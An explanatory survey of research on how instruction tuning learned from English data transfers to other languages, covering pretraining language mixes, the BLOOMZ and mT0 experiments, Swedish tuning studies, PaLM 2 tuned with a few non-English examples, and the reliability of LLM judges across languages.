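# How instruction following learned from English data carries over to other languages

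## Instruction tuning and how transfer between languages is measured

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. To turn one into a chat assistant, developers train it again, much more briefly, on examples of instructions and good responses, most of them in English. The resulting models still often follow instructions in other languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, meaning that training in one language improves performance in another. Since 2022 they have run many experiments to find out how far it extends and what it depends on.

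### Two rounds of training

In the first round of training, called pretraining, the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. It may well follow a question with more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

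Instruction tuning is the second round of training, and its text consists of instructions paired with good responses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took some of the pairs for *LIMA* from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. In one pair, the instruction is "How to cook an omelette?" and the response is the body of the article, lightly edited so that it opens as an answer. The model again learns by predicting tokens, and after enough pairs, its most likely continuation of a request is a response. Some researchers update all the weights (full fine-tuning), while others use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. English-only tuning uses only English instructions and responses.

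Instruction tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while tuning it on written examples took 4.9, or about 0.13% as much. A model is therefore unlikely to have learned much of its ability in Finnish during tuning, especially from English examples.

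### Languages in the pretraining text

So the pretraining text matters, and most of it is English. Few developers publish how much of their text is in each language. Meta did so for its model Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 89.70% English and 8.38% that the language classifier could not place, some of it programming code. German follows at 0.17% and French at 0.16%, down to Finnish at 0.03% and Croatian at 0.01%. Meta warned that such a model might not suit other languages. The table includes only languages with at least 0.005% of the text, and *MEXA* (2024) points out that this leaves out some of the web's most common languages. Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Thai are all missing. For GPT-3, *All Languages Matter* (2023) gives 92.65% English, with French second at 1.82% and Hindi at 0.01%.

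Outsiders have to estimate the mix of languages in newer models' training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had each base model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages in the output, assuming that it resembles the training text. They tested the method on Llama 2, whose language mix is public, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. These support the estimated order of the languages better than the exact percentages. They use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for comparison.

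| Share of text (%) | English | German | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 (published) | 92.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 (published) | 89.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 (estimate) | 74.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
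| Qwen 3 (estimate) | 73.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 22.8 |

Models pretrained overwhelmingly on English text, such as Llama 2, are called English-centric. Researchers also classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by how much text the pretraining data contains in each. Each study sets its own thresholds, and a language with hundreds of millions of speakers can still be low-resource.

Text collections used as English can contain large amounts of other languages, even when the share is small. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports the results of running a language classifier over six such collections. All six contained other languages, ranging from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens and often making up less than 1% of the total. One of the six, C4, had already been filtered to remove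 everything but English. Filters miss this text because their error rate is higher than the share of non-English text in the collection. They also mislabel English as foreign. In a collection of stories, about a quarter of the hand-checked lines that had been labeled foreign were English, many of them snippets of dialogue. Most of the lines that really were foreign were entirely in another language, while some mixed it with English and a few were translations.

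To see whether the stray non-English text in English pretraining data had any effect, Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested older English models on labelling parts of speech in dozens of languages. RoBERTa showed the clearest pattern. Its accuracy in a language rose with the amount of that language in the pretraining text (correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7) and depended much less on how closely the language's grammar resembled English. This is only a correlation, and labelling parts of speech is very different from following an instruction to write a recipe. The obvious follow-up was to retrain the models on entirely English text, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer thought this nearly impossible at scale.

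In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch on equal amounts of English and one other language, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that contain both languages. Without those documents, translation scores fell by 56%, and restoring only the translated pages recovered most of the loss. Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning hardly changed. A model apparently needs text in a language, but for many purposes it does not need documents that combine that language with English. Because these models had plenty of text in both languages, the result may not hold when there is very little in one of them.

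### The InstructGPT observation

The best-known early report of instruction following across languages is a side remark in OpenAI's March 2022 paper on InstructGPT. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. It first tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by contractors. It then trained a second model to predict how contractors ranked the tuned model's outputs. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to push the tuned model towards outputs that the second model scored highly. A classifier marked about 96% of the roughly 110,000 prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. The rest were spread across at least twenty other languages.

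"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that InstructGPT "sometimes follows instructions in different languages" and that it "often produces an output in English" when the instruction is in another language. The paper does not measure either tendency. Its example is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French.

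The French example illustrates transfer well but is weak evidence for it. OpenAI chose the prompt to show this behavior, though it did not pick among outputs. The prompt ends with "en français", so the user had specified the language. French was also the most common language in GPT-3's pretraining text after English. During the last training step, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text back in, which may have helped the model keep its French. Later researchers had to remove these complications one at a time.

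Transfer is still puzzling, because an English instruction and response about omelettes contain no information about what to do with a request in Finnish. Tuning could have taught the model to answer English requests and left it continuing Finnish ones with more Finnish questions. It could also have taught the model to answer everything in English. If the model instead gives a sensible response in Finnish, tuning must have changed something inside it that the two languages share.

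### The standard experiment

Most later studies start with a base model, because an already tuned model may have been trained on instructions in many languages. The researchers tune copies of it on different mixtures of languages, usually including an English-only one. They then give every copy the same test requests in several languages and score the responses. Languages in the tuning data are called "seen" and all others "unseen", even if they were common in the pretraining text. For instance, in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned Llama 2 on about 15,000 English instruction-response pairs and tested it with 113 requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian.

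The conclusion depends on which models or languages are compared. Comparing a model tuned only on English with its base model, in a language absent from the tuning data such as French, measures how much transferred. Comparing the tuned model's French responses with its English ones measures the remaining gap, and tuning another copy partly on French shows how much of that gap French examples can close. Test requests are usually translated from English, which slightly favors English-centric models because, as Takase and Honda note, translated benchmarks keep the concepts and subject matter of the English originals.

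Scoring responses is difficult because they can fail in unrelated ways. Suppose someone asks in Finnish how to cook an omelette. A flawless English recipe is in the wrong language, and a Finnish recipe with invented words has poor fluency. A fluent Finnish recipe that says to boil the eggs in their shells is factually wrong, and a fluent, true Finnish sentence that only advises the reader to consult a cookbook is unhelpful. Chirkova and Nikoulina argue that a single helpfulness score cannot distinguish these failures, and they score six qualities from 0 to 2: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. The failures probably need different remedies as well. A few Finnish examples might teach a model to answer in Finnish, but they seem unlikely to supply missing facts.

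Language is the easiest of these to check by machine. A classifier identifies the language of each response, and the share that matches the user's request is called response-language agreement. Some tasks, such as school arithmetic, have one right answer that a program can compare with the output. For open requests, researchers want human readers, but they are expensive to hire and hard to find when a study covers twenty languages. Most researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses.

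A judge model works from a written prompt. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) includes a prompt for question answering that gives the model its role, the language, the context, the question and the answer. The model must disregard length and write a one- or two-sentence justification followed by "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges give scores or pick the better of two responses. A system's win rate is the share of requests on which the judge picks its response.

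Using a language model as a judge works fairly well in English. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 78 to 79% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Known faults include a bias toward long answers, toward answers in a particular position (first or second), and toward the judge's own output. These faults matter more outside English. Chirkova and Nikoulina found lower agreement between people and their judge, GPT-3.5. In one case, for the non-English responses of a model tuned on only 1,000 English pairs, the judge's average helpfulness score was 1.52 out of 2, while the human average was 0.94. They attributed the gap to the length of the responses. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, found that their judge sometimes did not penalize responses in the wrong language, so they checked the language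 separately.

Fu and Liu tested whether judges reach the same verdict on an answer in every language. They gave five judges five tasks, each with the same correct answers in four to about twenty languages. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and it was worst for low-resource languages. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because kappa comes out low whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same, and here nearly all of them should be "correct". For one judge on reading questions, a kappa of 0.30 went with 97% accuracy, which implies matching verdicts in about 96% of language pairs. But on arithmetic, the same calculation for the stronger GPT-4o gives a mismatch in roughly one pair out of five, which is enough to hide a modest difference between two tuned models.

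*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 studies, warns that LLM judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages and that most studies rely on a single judge. Transfer to those languages can therefore look better than a native reader would find it.

### Replacing English examples or adding to them

Studies of non-English tuning data also differ in whether they replace English data or add to it. One design replaces 100 of 1,000 English pairs with Finnish ones, keeping the total fixed as Kew and colleagues did in their mixtures. If English performance then drops, the cause may be interference from Finnish or just the loss of 100 English pairs. Another design keeps all 1,000 English pairs and adds 1,000 Finnish ones. If performance then improves in every language, the cause may be the new language or just the extra data.

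Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, describe this problem and reduce it by using parallel data, the same examples translated into each language. Adding Finnish then adds no new tasks, and the amount of English stays fixed. Some of the problem remains, because a model tuned in ten languages still goes through ten times as many examples on each pass as a model tuned in English alone. Replacement suits a developer with a fixed budget for examples, while addition suits one who already has the English data and is deciding whether to pay for translation.

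### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One explanation for the transfer comes from work on English. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. To test this, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompt-response pairs, and human raters judged its responses as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases. Applied across languages, the hypothesis predicts that English-only tuning will bring out instruction following in any language the base model already handles well, that it will do little for a language the model barely knows, and that adding examples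 in a language will change the form of the responses more than their accuracy. The precision of these predictions depends on how the hypothesis is worded, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have never had precise definitions. For example, replying in the user's own language could count as a format or as an ability, and anyone who tests the hypothesis by looking for the ability in the base model before tuning has to decide which.

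## BLOOM and mT5 tuned on English tasks

In November 2022, eight months after OpenAI's remark about InstructGPT, a research collaboration called BigScience published the first large experiment on transfer. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, tuned two families of openly available base models and tested them in about two dozen languages. (Later papers usually credit the work to Niklas Muennighoff, who did most of the writing.)

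BLOOM and mT5 were designed to be multilingual, unlike GPT-3 and Llama 2. BigScience pretrained BLOOM on ROOTS, which contains text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages and is about 30% English. Google pretrained mT5 on text in 101 languages. The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, and the largest mT5 has 13 billion. Because BLOOM was pretrained on a great deal of French and Spanish, instruction following learned from English had a better chance of transferring than it would have in an English-centric model.

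### Three sets of training examples

The researchers made the training examples from existing datasets for tasks such as summarization or judging the sentiment of a review, rather than from chats. They used templates to turn each item into an instruction. For example, BigScience's *P3 Prompting dataset* includes this template for a pair of sentences: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The possible responses are yes, maybe and no.

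The first training set, P3, puts English data into English templates. Tuning only on this English set produced BLOOMZ-P3 and mT0-P3. The second set, xP3, covers 46 languages but keeps the templates in English, so a Chinese film review comes with an English question about whether it is positive. Tuning on xP3 produced BLOOMZ and mT0. For the third set, xP3mt, the researchers machine-translated many of the templates into the language of the data, so the Chinese review comes with a Chinese question. Tuning on xP3mt produced BLOOMZ-MT and mT0-MT.

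P3 and xP3 differ in tasks as well as language. To build xP3, the researchers added 30 datasets, including new kinds of task such as translation, simplification and writing code. They tuned all three versions of a model for the same number of steps, and English makes up only 39% of xP3. BLOOMZ was therefore tuned on much less English than BLOOMZ-P3, but on a wider range of tasks. Tuning the largest BLOOMZ took about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number used to pretrain BLOOM.

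### Scoring by likelihood

The researchers kept several kinds of task out of training and used them as tests. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences in one of 15 languages and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In XStoryCloze, it chooses between two endings to a short story, in XCOPA between two possible causes or effects, and in XWinograd between two nouns that a pronoun could refer to.

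The model did not have to write anything in these tests. A program calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the permitted answers and recorded the likeliest one as its choice. For an answer made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a prompt x, the score is

log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

One English pair in XNLI has the premise "The Inglethorps did not appear" and the hypothesis "The Inglethorps were the first ones to turn up". Suppose that, with the template above, the scores are −2.9 for "yes", −4.0 for "maybe" and −1.6 for "no". The program records "no", the highest-scoring answer, which is correct. If it wrote freely, the same model might produce another question or an answer in the wrong language, and this method would not detect this. Random guessing gets 33% on XNLI and 50% on the other three tests.

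### Gains from English-only tuning

Before tuning, BLOOM did little better than guessing. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this to testing it without examples and without adjusting the prompts, so the low scores do not prove it failed to understand the sentences. Tuning on P3 alone raised its score on sentence completion in many languages by over 50% in relative terms. Since BLOOM started at about 50% correct, this implies a score above 75%.

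BigScience's web pages for the two models, *bloomz-p3* and *bloomz*, give scores for each language. BigScience notes that these scores are for the best-performing template, whereas the paper reports the median of five. The table compares each language's XNLI score with its share of the sentences in a sample of ROOTS.

| Language | Share of sampled ROOTS (%) | BLOOMZ-P3, English-only (%) | BLOOMZ, 46 languages (%) |
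|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.23 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| French | 15.73 | 58.0 | 61.4 |
| Spanish | 13.38 | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| German | 0.21 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| Bulgarian | 0.05 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| Russian | 0.03 | 50.1 | 54.0 |
| Greek | 0.03 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| Turkish | 0.03 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| Thai | 0.006 | 42.3 | 43.8 |

After English-only tuning, BLOOMZ-P3 was almost as accurate in Spanish as in English, so nearly everything it had learned about this task transferred to a language with plenty of pretraining text. Its scores were lower in languages with little pretraining text. Since none of the other languages had tuning data, the differences among them must come from pretraining, the languages themselves or the test translations.

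Tuning on multilingual tasks improved the results further, though it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the added languages. On XNLI, English scores rose the most, by nearly eight points, even though BLOOMZ saw less English during tuning. Sutawika and colleagues attribute better English scores to the added tasks and prompts, which probably helped in other languages too. On story endings, the two models scored within about two points of each other in every language. In later work on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, tuned in one to ten languages, the benefit of more languages also depended on the task.

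### Thai and other languages left out of training

BigScience did not deliberately include Thai, Turkish or Greek in BLOOM's pretraining text, and none of them is in xP3. BLOOMZ still scored above chance on XNLI in all three. Its ten-point margin over chance in Thai is too large to be luck with 2,490 sentence pairs in each language.

To check whether BLOOM had really never processed these languages, the researchers sampled 1% of the documents in ROOTS, about 51 million, and ran a language classifier on every sentence. They found stray text in these languages, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer had in English collections. Thai made up 0.006% of the sample, which would be about 20 million tokens over all of pretraining. Much of the stray Russian was in documents labelled as English, and some was in computer code.

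Twenty million tokens is very little for a language model, but it is still a substantial amount of Thai text, so Burmese is a better test of what happens with almost none. Burmese made up 0.00003% of the pretraining data, or roughly 100,000 tokens by the same calculation. On Burmese story endings, both BLOOMZ-P3 and BLOOMZ scored between 52 and 53%, barely above guessing. In Russian, which had about a thousand times as much text, they scored 80% and 82%, respectively. Tuning does not seem to have taught BLOOM a language that was nearly absent from its pretraining data.

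Sutawika and colleagues also considered whether a model could do well on XNLI without understanding the language. If the two sentences look alike, for example, the first may be more likely to imply the second. They measured similarity by edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. In Thai, the average distance was 79.1 when the first sentence implied the second, 81.5 when it contradicted it and 82.6 when it did neither. Turkish and Greek showed the same order, with similarly small differences. The researchers concluded that edit distance alone probably could not explain the scores.

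That conclusion is reasonable, but the check covers only one shortcut. A model could also use numbers, names in Latin letters or a few common words such as "not", and partial strategies like these could easily produce a score of 44%. The Thai result is good evidence that a little stray text can be useful, but not that the model understands Thai.

### Prompts in the user's language

In the results so far, the instruction was always in English. The model read a pair of Thai or Spanish sentences inside an English question and chose among English answers. Someone who speaks only Spanish would also write the question in Spanish, so the researchers tested translated prompts too.

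| Test | BLOOMZ, English prompts (%) | BLOOMZ, machine-translated prompts (%) | BLOOMZ-MT, English prompts (%) | BLOOMZ-MT, machine-translated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 53.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 41.2 |
| XCOPA | 72.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| XStoryCloze | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| XWinograd | 60.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |

On XNLI, BLOOMZ scored about 53% with English prompts, about 40% with prompts translated by volunteers, and lower still with machine-translated prompts. Much of its apparent ability to do the task in other languages therefore depended on the English question. On the other three tests, the language of the prompt hardly mattered. This is probably because the answers in those tests are sentences or words from the test item itself, so a model can pick the more sensible one without relying much on the instruction. In XNLI, the answers are labels such as "yes"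 and "maybe", which mean nothing without the question, and translating the prompt may change the labels too.

Training on translated prompts helped somewhat. BLOOMZ-MT reached about 44% on the human-translated XNLI prompts but lost four points on the English ones. It did not help in languages like Thai that were missing from both rounds of training. In those languages, translating the prompts cut BLOOMZ's average on XNLI from 45.7% to 36.5%, close to chance, and BLOOMZ-MT did slightly worse.

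The mT0 results are more encouraging. The same languages appear in mT5's pretraining text but not in xP3. Although the 13-billion-parameter mT0 was tuned only on English prompts, it could still make some use of prompts in these languages. It scored 41.9% on XNLI with translated prompts, against 48.5% with English ones.

### Writing longer responses

The researchers also tested the models on tasks that require writing. During tuning, accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks kept rising, while scores for translation and summarization jumped at first and then declined because most training responses in xP3 are a single sentence or less. On HumanEval, a test of completing Python functions, BLOOMZ wrote an average of 144 characters per solution, while untuned BLOOM wrote 247. BLOOMZ also solved fewer problems on the first try (12.1% versus 15.5%).

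Sutawika and colleagues tuned a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM on 13 billion tokens and had it translate long legal documents between English and French. The reference translations averaged 1,965 characters, but the model stopped after 122. It scored zero on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and multiplies it by a penalty for short output. The penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. With r about 16 times c, it is around 0.0000003, so even a flawless first sentence would score almost zero. When the researchers blocked the model from ending its response before 768 tokens, BLEU rose to 9.05. The model could evidently translate to some extent, but tuning had taught it to stop early.

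Giving long responses more weight in training made the output longer but reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks by 10%. For the final models, the researchers stopped tuning earlier and added some tasks with long responses.

A few sample outputs in the paper are closer to what a chat user would see. When BLOOMZ was asked in a language other than English to judge a review of *Star Wars*, its answer fit the question but was in English, as InstructGPT's answers often were. Naming the desired language in the prompt usually solved this. BLOOMZ was also asked for a fable with a given moral, and it produced one good story and one that missed the point, which the researchers picked from 16 attempts.

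The experiment is therefore strong evidence that task skills learned in English transfer to languages the base model knows well. It is much weaker evidence that conversational skills transfer, because most of the prompts were in English and the scored answers were short and fixed in advance. Open-ended responses needed a separate test, such as the later one on PaLM 2 with forty non-English examples.

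### A contrary result from Swedish

Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, cite a Swedish study as contradicting the BLOOM findings. In that study, *Making Instruction Finetuning Accessible to Non-English Languages*, Holmström and Doostmohammadi (2023) machine-translated about 68,000 English instructions and responses into Swedish. They then tuned two base models of 1.3 billion parameters on the translations: GPT-SW3, whose pretraining text was 26% Swedish, and OPT, which was pretrained mostly on English.

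After tuning, GPT-SW3's ROUGE-L score on Swedish test instructions rose from 0.08 to 0.54 and OPT's from 0.07 to 0.45. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. People who rated a small set of responses from 1 to 3 saw a clearer difference between the models. OPT's Swedish was nearly as natural as GPT-SW3's (2.25 against 2.39), but its responses were much less relevant (1.59 against 2.38) and less often correct (1.33 against 1.84). Tuning also made both models worse at predicting Swedish news articles, perhaps because of errors in the translations, so better command of Swedish is unlikely to explain the gains.

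The Swedish and BLOOM results conflict less than they seem to. Holmström and Doostmohammadi did not tune either of their models on the English originals, so their results cannot show that Swedish examples work better than English ones. They do show that tuning on Swedish is better than no tuning, and that it helps to start with a model that knows Swedish. The BLOOM results are compatible with both findings. Weber and colleagues suggest that the template-based responses in the BLOOM experiment were too uniform and too unlike human writing. That is a good reason to doubt that its results apply to chat, but the Swedish study still did not test transfer.

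A year later, the same researchers, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, came close to running the missing comparison. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), they tuned Llama 2 and a larger GPT-SW3 on English, on Swedish and on both. However, they tested the English-tuned models only in English and the Swedish-tuned ones only in Swedish, because they were studying scoring methods. They found that ROUGE-L matches human judgment well for short English answers but is unreliable for some other tasks, which also makes the 2023 scores weaker evidence.

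Newer models have a much smaller gap in Swedish, at least on exam-style questions. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares ten models on the same medical questions in both languages. All ten were less accurate in Swedish. The gap was at most 2.7 points when they reasoned before answering, but 10.5 to 12.4 points for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that answered directly. The researchers also tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to Swedish or bilingual questions, and its accuracy in Swedish rose from 23.5% to 52.0%. Small models that learned to reason in English did better than those that learned from reasoning rewritten in Swedish, although the comparison was not controlled.

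## PaLM 2 with forty non-English examples

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on open-ended requests such as "How to keep a dog hydrated?", whereas the tests in the BLOOM experiment mostly had short, fixed answers. The researchers used PaLM 2, a family of models that Google pretrained on text in hundreds of languages. They wanted to know how far instruction following spreads from a single tuning language, and what changes when a few examples in other languages replace English ones.

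### Twelve languages with the same examples

The base model was PaLM 2-S, one of the smaller PaLM 2 models. For tuning data, the researchers combined the 1,000 English pairs from LIMA with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of chats written by volunteers. They kept only the first request and response of each chat. They used Google Translate to translate all 4,640 pairs into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. They also translated 617 test instructions into the same languages.

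The examples have the same content in every language, so a difference between a Finnish-tuned and a Hindi-tuned model cannot come from better examples, except through the quality of the translation. Every model also got the same amount of training, up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples, or more than fifty passes over the data.

The judge was PaLM 2-L, a larger model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. It read a request and two responses and chose the better one. Since judges tend to favor the response in a particular position, it compared each pair twice, once in each order. A response won if the judge chose it both times. If the two choices differed, the pair counted as a tie.

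### The side-by-side score

A win is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the score is the average over all test instructions, as a percentage. The opponent is always a copy of PaLM 2-S tuned on the full set of 4,640 examples in the test language. Suppose that an English-tuned model takes the Finnish test against the Finnish-tuned model and has 200 wins, 150 ties and 267 losses. Its score is

100 × (200 + 0.5 × 150) / 617 = 44.6%

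With 617 instructions, chance could move this result by about three points either way, so the English-tuned model in the example really is somewhat worse.

A score of 50% means that the two models are equally good in Finnish, but both may be worse in Finnish than in English. If the Finnish-tuned model writes clumsy sentences and gets facts wrong, a model with the same faults scores 50% against it. Because the opponents differ, a 48 in Swahili and a 42 in Spanish do not show that the first model's Swahili is better than the second model's Spanish.

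An unreliable judge also pushes scores toward 50%, which can be mistaken for excellent transfer. If the judge could not read Swahili and always chose the first response, every pair would be a tie and every model would score exactly 50%. Random choices would give the same average.

Shaham and colleagues checked the judge by having two native speakers compare responses to 50 instructions in each of four languages. Matching verdicts counted as 1, opposite ones as 0, and cases where only one side called a tie as 0.5.

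| Agreement (%) | English | Spanish | Russian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and person | 79.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Two people | 85.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 |

Random verdicts would score at least 50% on this measure, so 75% is decent but not very high. In Spanish and Russian, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Any bias the judge has toward its own model family should matter little here, because both responses always came from copies of PaLM 2-S.

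The check leaves out Swahili, Estonian and Hindi, the languages of most concern. Fu and Liu found that the judges they tested were more likely to repeat their English verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German than in Telugu. They also found that neither larger judges nor ones trained on more languages were reliably more consistent. Agreement in Swahili could well be below 75%, and the Swahili scores are less trustworthy than the Spanish ones.

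### Tuning in a single language

The researchers first tuned twelve models, each in a different language, and tested all of them in all twelve languages. They compared each model with the untuned base model and the usual comparison models. Tuning in any one of the languages improved on the base model's responses in all twelve. This is the most direct evidence of transfer in the study, although the base model is a weak baseline because it never learned to answer requests.

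The English-tuned model did best on average against the models tuned in the test language, and the Italian- and Spanish-tuned models were also consistently strong. The Hindi-tuned model had the lowest average but still scored above 30 in nine of the other eleven languages. The score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. So Hindi examples taught PaLM 2 a good deal about answering in Czech or Chinese, but clearly less than examples in those languages did.

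English may lead partly because its tuning responses were the originals, whereas every other model learned to imitate the output of Google Translate, errors included. Where the translations are bad, the opponent, which is tuned in the test language, has also learned from 4,640 flawed responses, so a score of 50% against it is easier to reach.

Some evidence suggests that translation quality matters less than one might fear. In *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Soykan and Şahin (2024) scored the translated instructions in a dataset of 52 languages by how closely their meaning matched the English. Models did not do significantly better in the languages with better translations. But the tests were multiple-choice, so they did not measure how well the models wrote.

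Shaham and colleagues also checked whether the models responded in the right language. They read 20 random responses in each test language from models tuned in other languages, and 239 of the 240 were in the language of the request. They attribute this to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining, since models built on the English-centric Llama often reply in the wrong language. In experiments by Kew and colleagues, Llama 2 needed at least a second tuning language. The PaLM 2 results may therefore be too optimistic for base models that don't already handle many languages well.

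### Replacing one percent of the English examples

For the next set of models, the researchers split a chosen share of the examples evenly among the twelve languages and left the rest in English. Each example appeared once, in one language, so the total stayed at 4,640. The smallest share, 1%, put about 40 non-English examples into the data, or three or four per language. The other shares ran from 10% to 100% in steps of ten.

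Those 40 examples greatly improved the non-English scores. Replacing much more of the English data reduced the English score, so a developer with a fixed budget gains the most from the first few dozen non-English examples. Zhou and colleagues had used 1,000 examples for English alone. Adding a language here took far fewer, perhaps because the model had already learned most of the task from the English examples.

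It is less clear what the 40 examples taught. They may have taught the model to answer in the user's language, although the sample of 240 responses suggests that it mostly did so already. But that sample would have included only about 20 non-English responses from the English-tuned model, so a modest language problem could have gone unnoticed before the added examples fixed it. If one in ten of the model's non-English responses were in the wrong language, a sample of 20 would contain at most one of them about 39% of the time. The examples may instead have improved the wording or the level of detail, and a verdict on which response is "better" does not show which of these changed.

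At the other extreme, the evenly mixed set had about 387 examples in each language. The model tuned on it did about as well as the single-language models, or better, in eight of the twelve languages, although each single-language model had twelve times as many examples in its own language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, had similarly found, with other base models and machine-translated instructions, that one model tuned on several languages matched or beat separate models for each, given the same amount of computation. A developer serving twelve languages therefore has little reason to tune twelve models.

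### Languages missing from the mixture

So far, every test language had at least three examples in the mixture. To test whether languages with no examples would also improve, Shaham and colleagues repeated the experiment with only six tuning languages: English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. The 1% mixture had roughly eight examples in each non-English language. Scores again rose quickly in those five languages, and also rose in Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi and Spanish, which had no tuning examples.

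This is the most surprising result, because a few Finnish and Arabic examples cannot have taught the model anything about Chinese. They may have kept the model from tying its new behavior to English, so that it learned to answer requests in any language, but nobody examined the model's internals to check this. Four of the six languages missing from the mixture are also related to one in it (Estonian to Finnish, Spanish to Italian, Hebrew to Arabic, Czech to Russian), so some of the gain could have come from similarity between languages.

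### Two, four or fourteen languages

In another experiment, the researchers divided a fixed number of examples equally among one to six languages. They added the languages in three orders and tested the models on the six missing languages.

| Number of tuning languages | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finnish | Swahili | Italian |
| 2 | + English | + Italian | + Finnish |
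| 3 | + Russian | + Arabic | + English |
| 4 | + Italian | + English | + Arabic |
| 5 | + Swahili | + Finnish | + Russian |
| 6 | + Arabic | + Russian | + Swahili |

The average score rose with the second, third and fourth languages, almost reached 50, and then stayed level. Shaham and colleagues concluded that a few languages are enough for most of the benefit.

However, none of the orders starts with English, which was the best single source. English is in one of the three mixtures at two languages, in two at three languages, and in all three from four languages onward. The average would therefore rise up to four languages and then level off even if only the presence of English mattered.

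A further test removes much of this doubt for the step from one language to two, though no such test supports the number four. The researchers divided the twelve languages into six random pairs and tuned one model per pair, using half of the examples in each language. Each two-language model did better on the other ten languages than either of the matching single-language models. One pair was English and Spanish, so a second language helped even compared with English alone.

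Later experiments do not give a consistent number either. Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model 52 times, adding one language each time. On two of three multiple-choice tests, average accuracy kept rising well past a handful of languages, with diminishing returns. But each new language also added a translated copy of the data, and many of the test languages were among those added. Basque was in BLOOM's pretraining text but never in the tuning data. Tuning helped in Basque, but adding more languages made no clear difference. That fits the leveling off on PaLM 2, which was also in languages without tuning examples.

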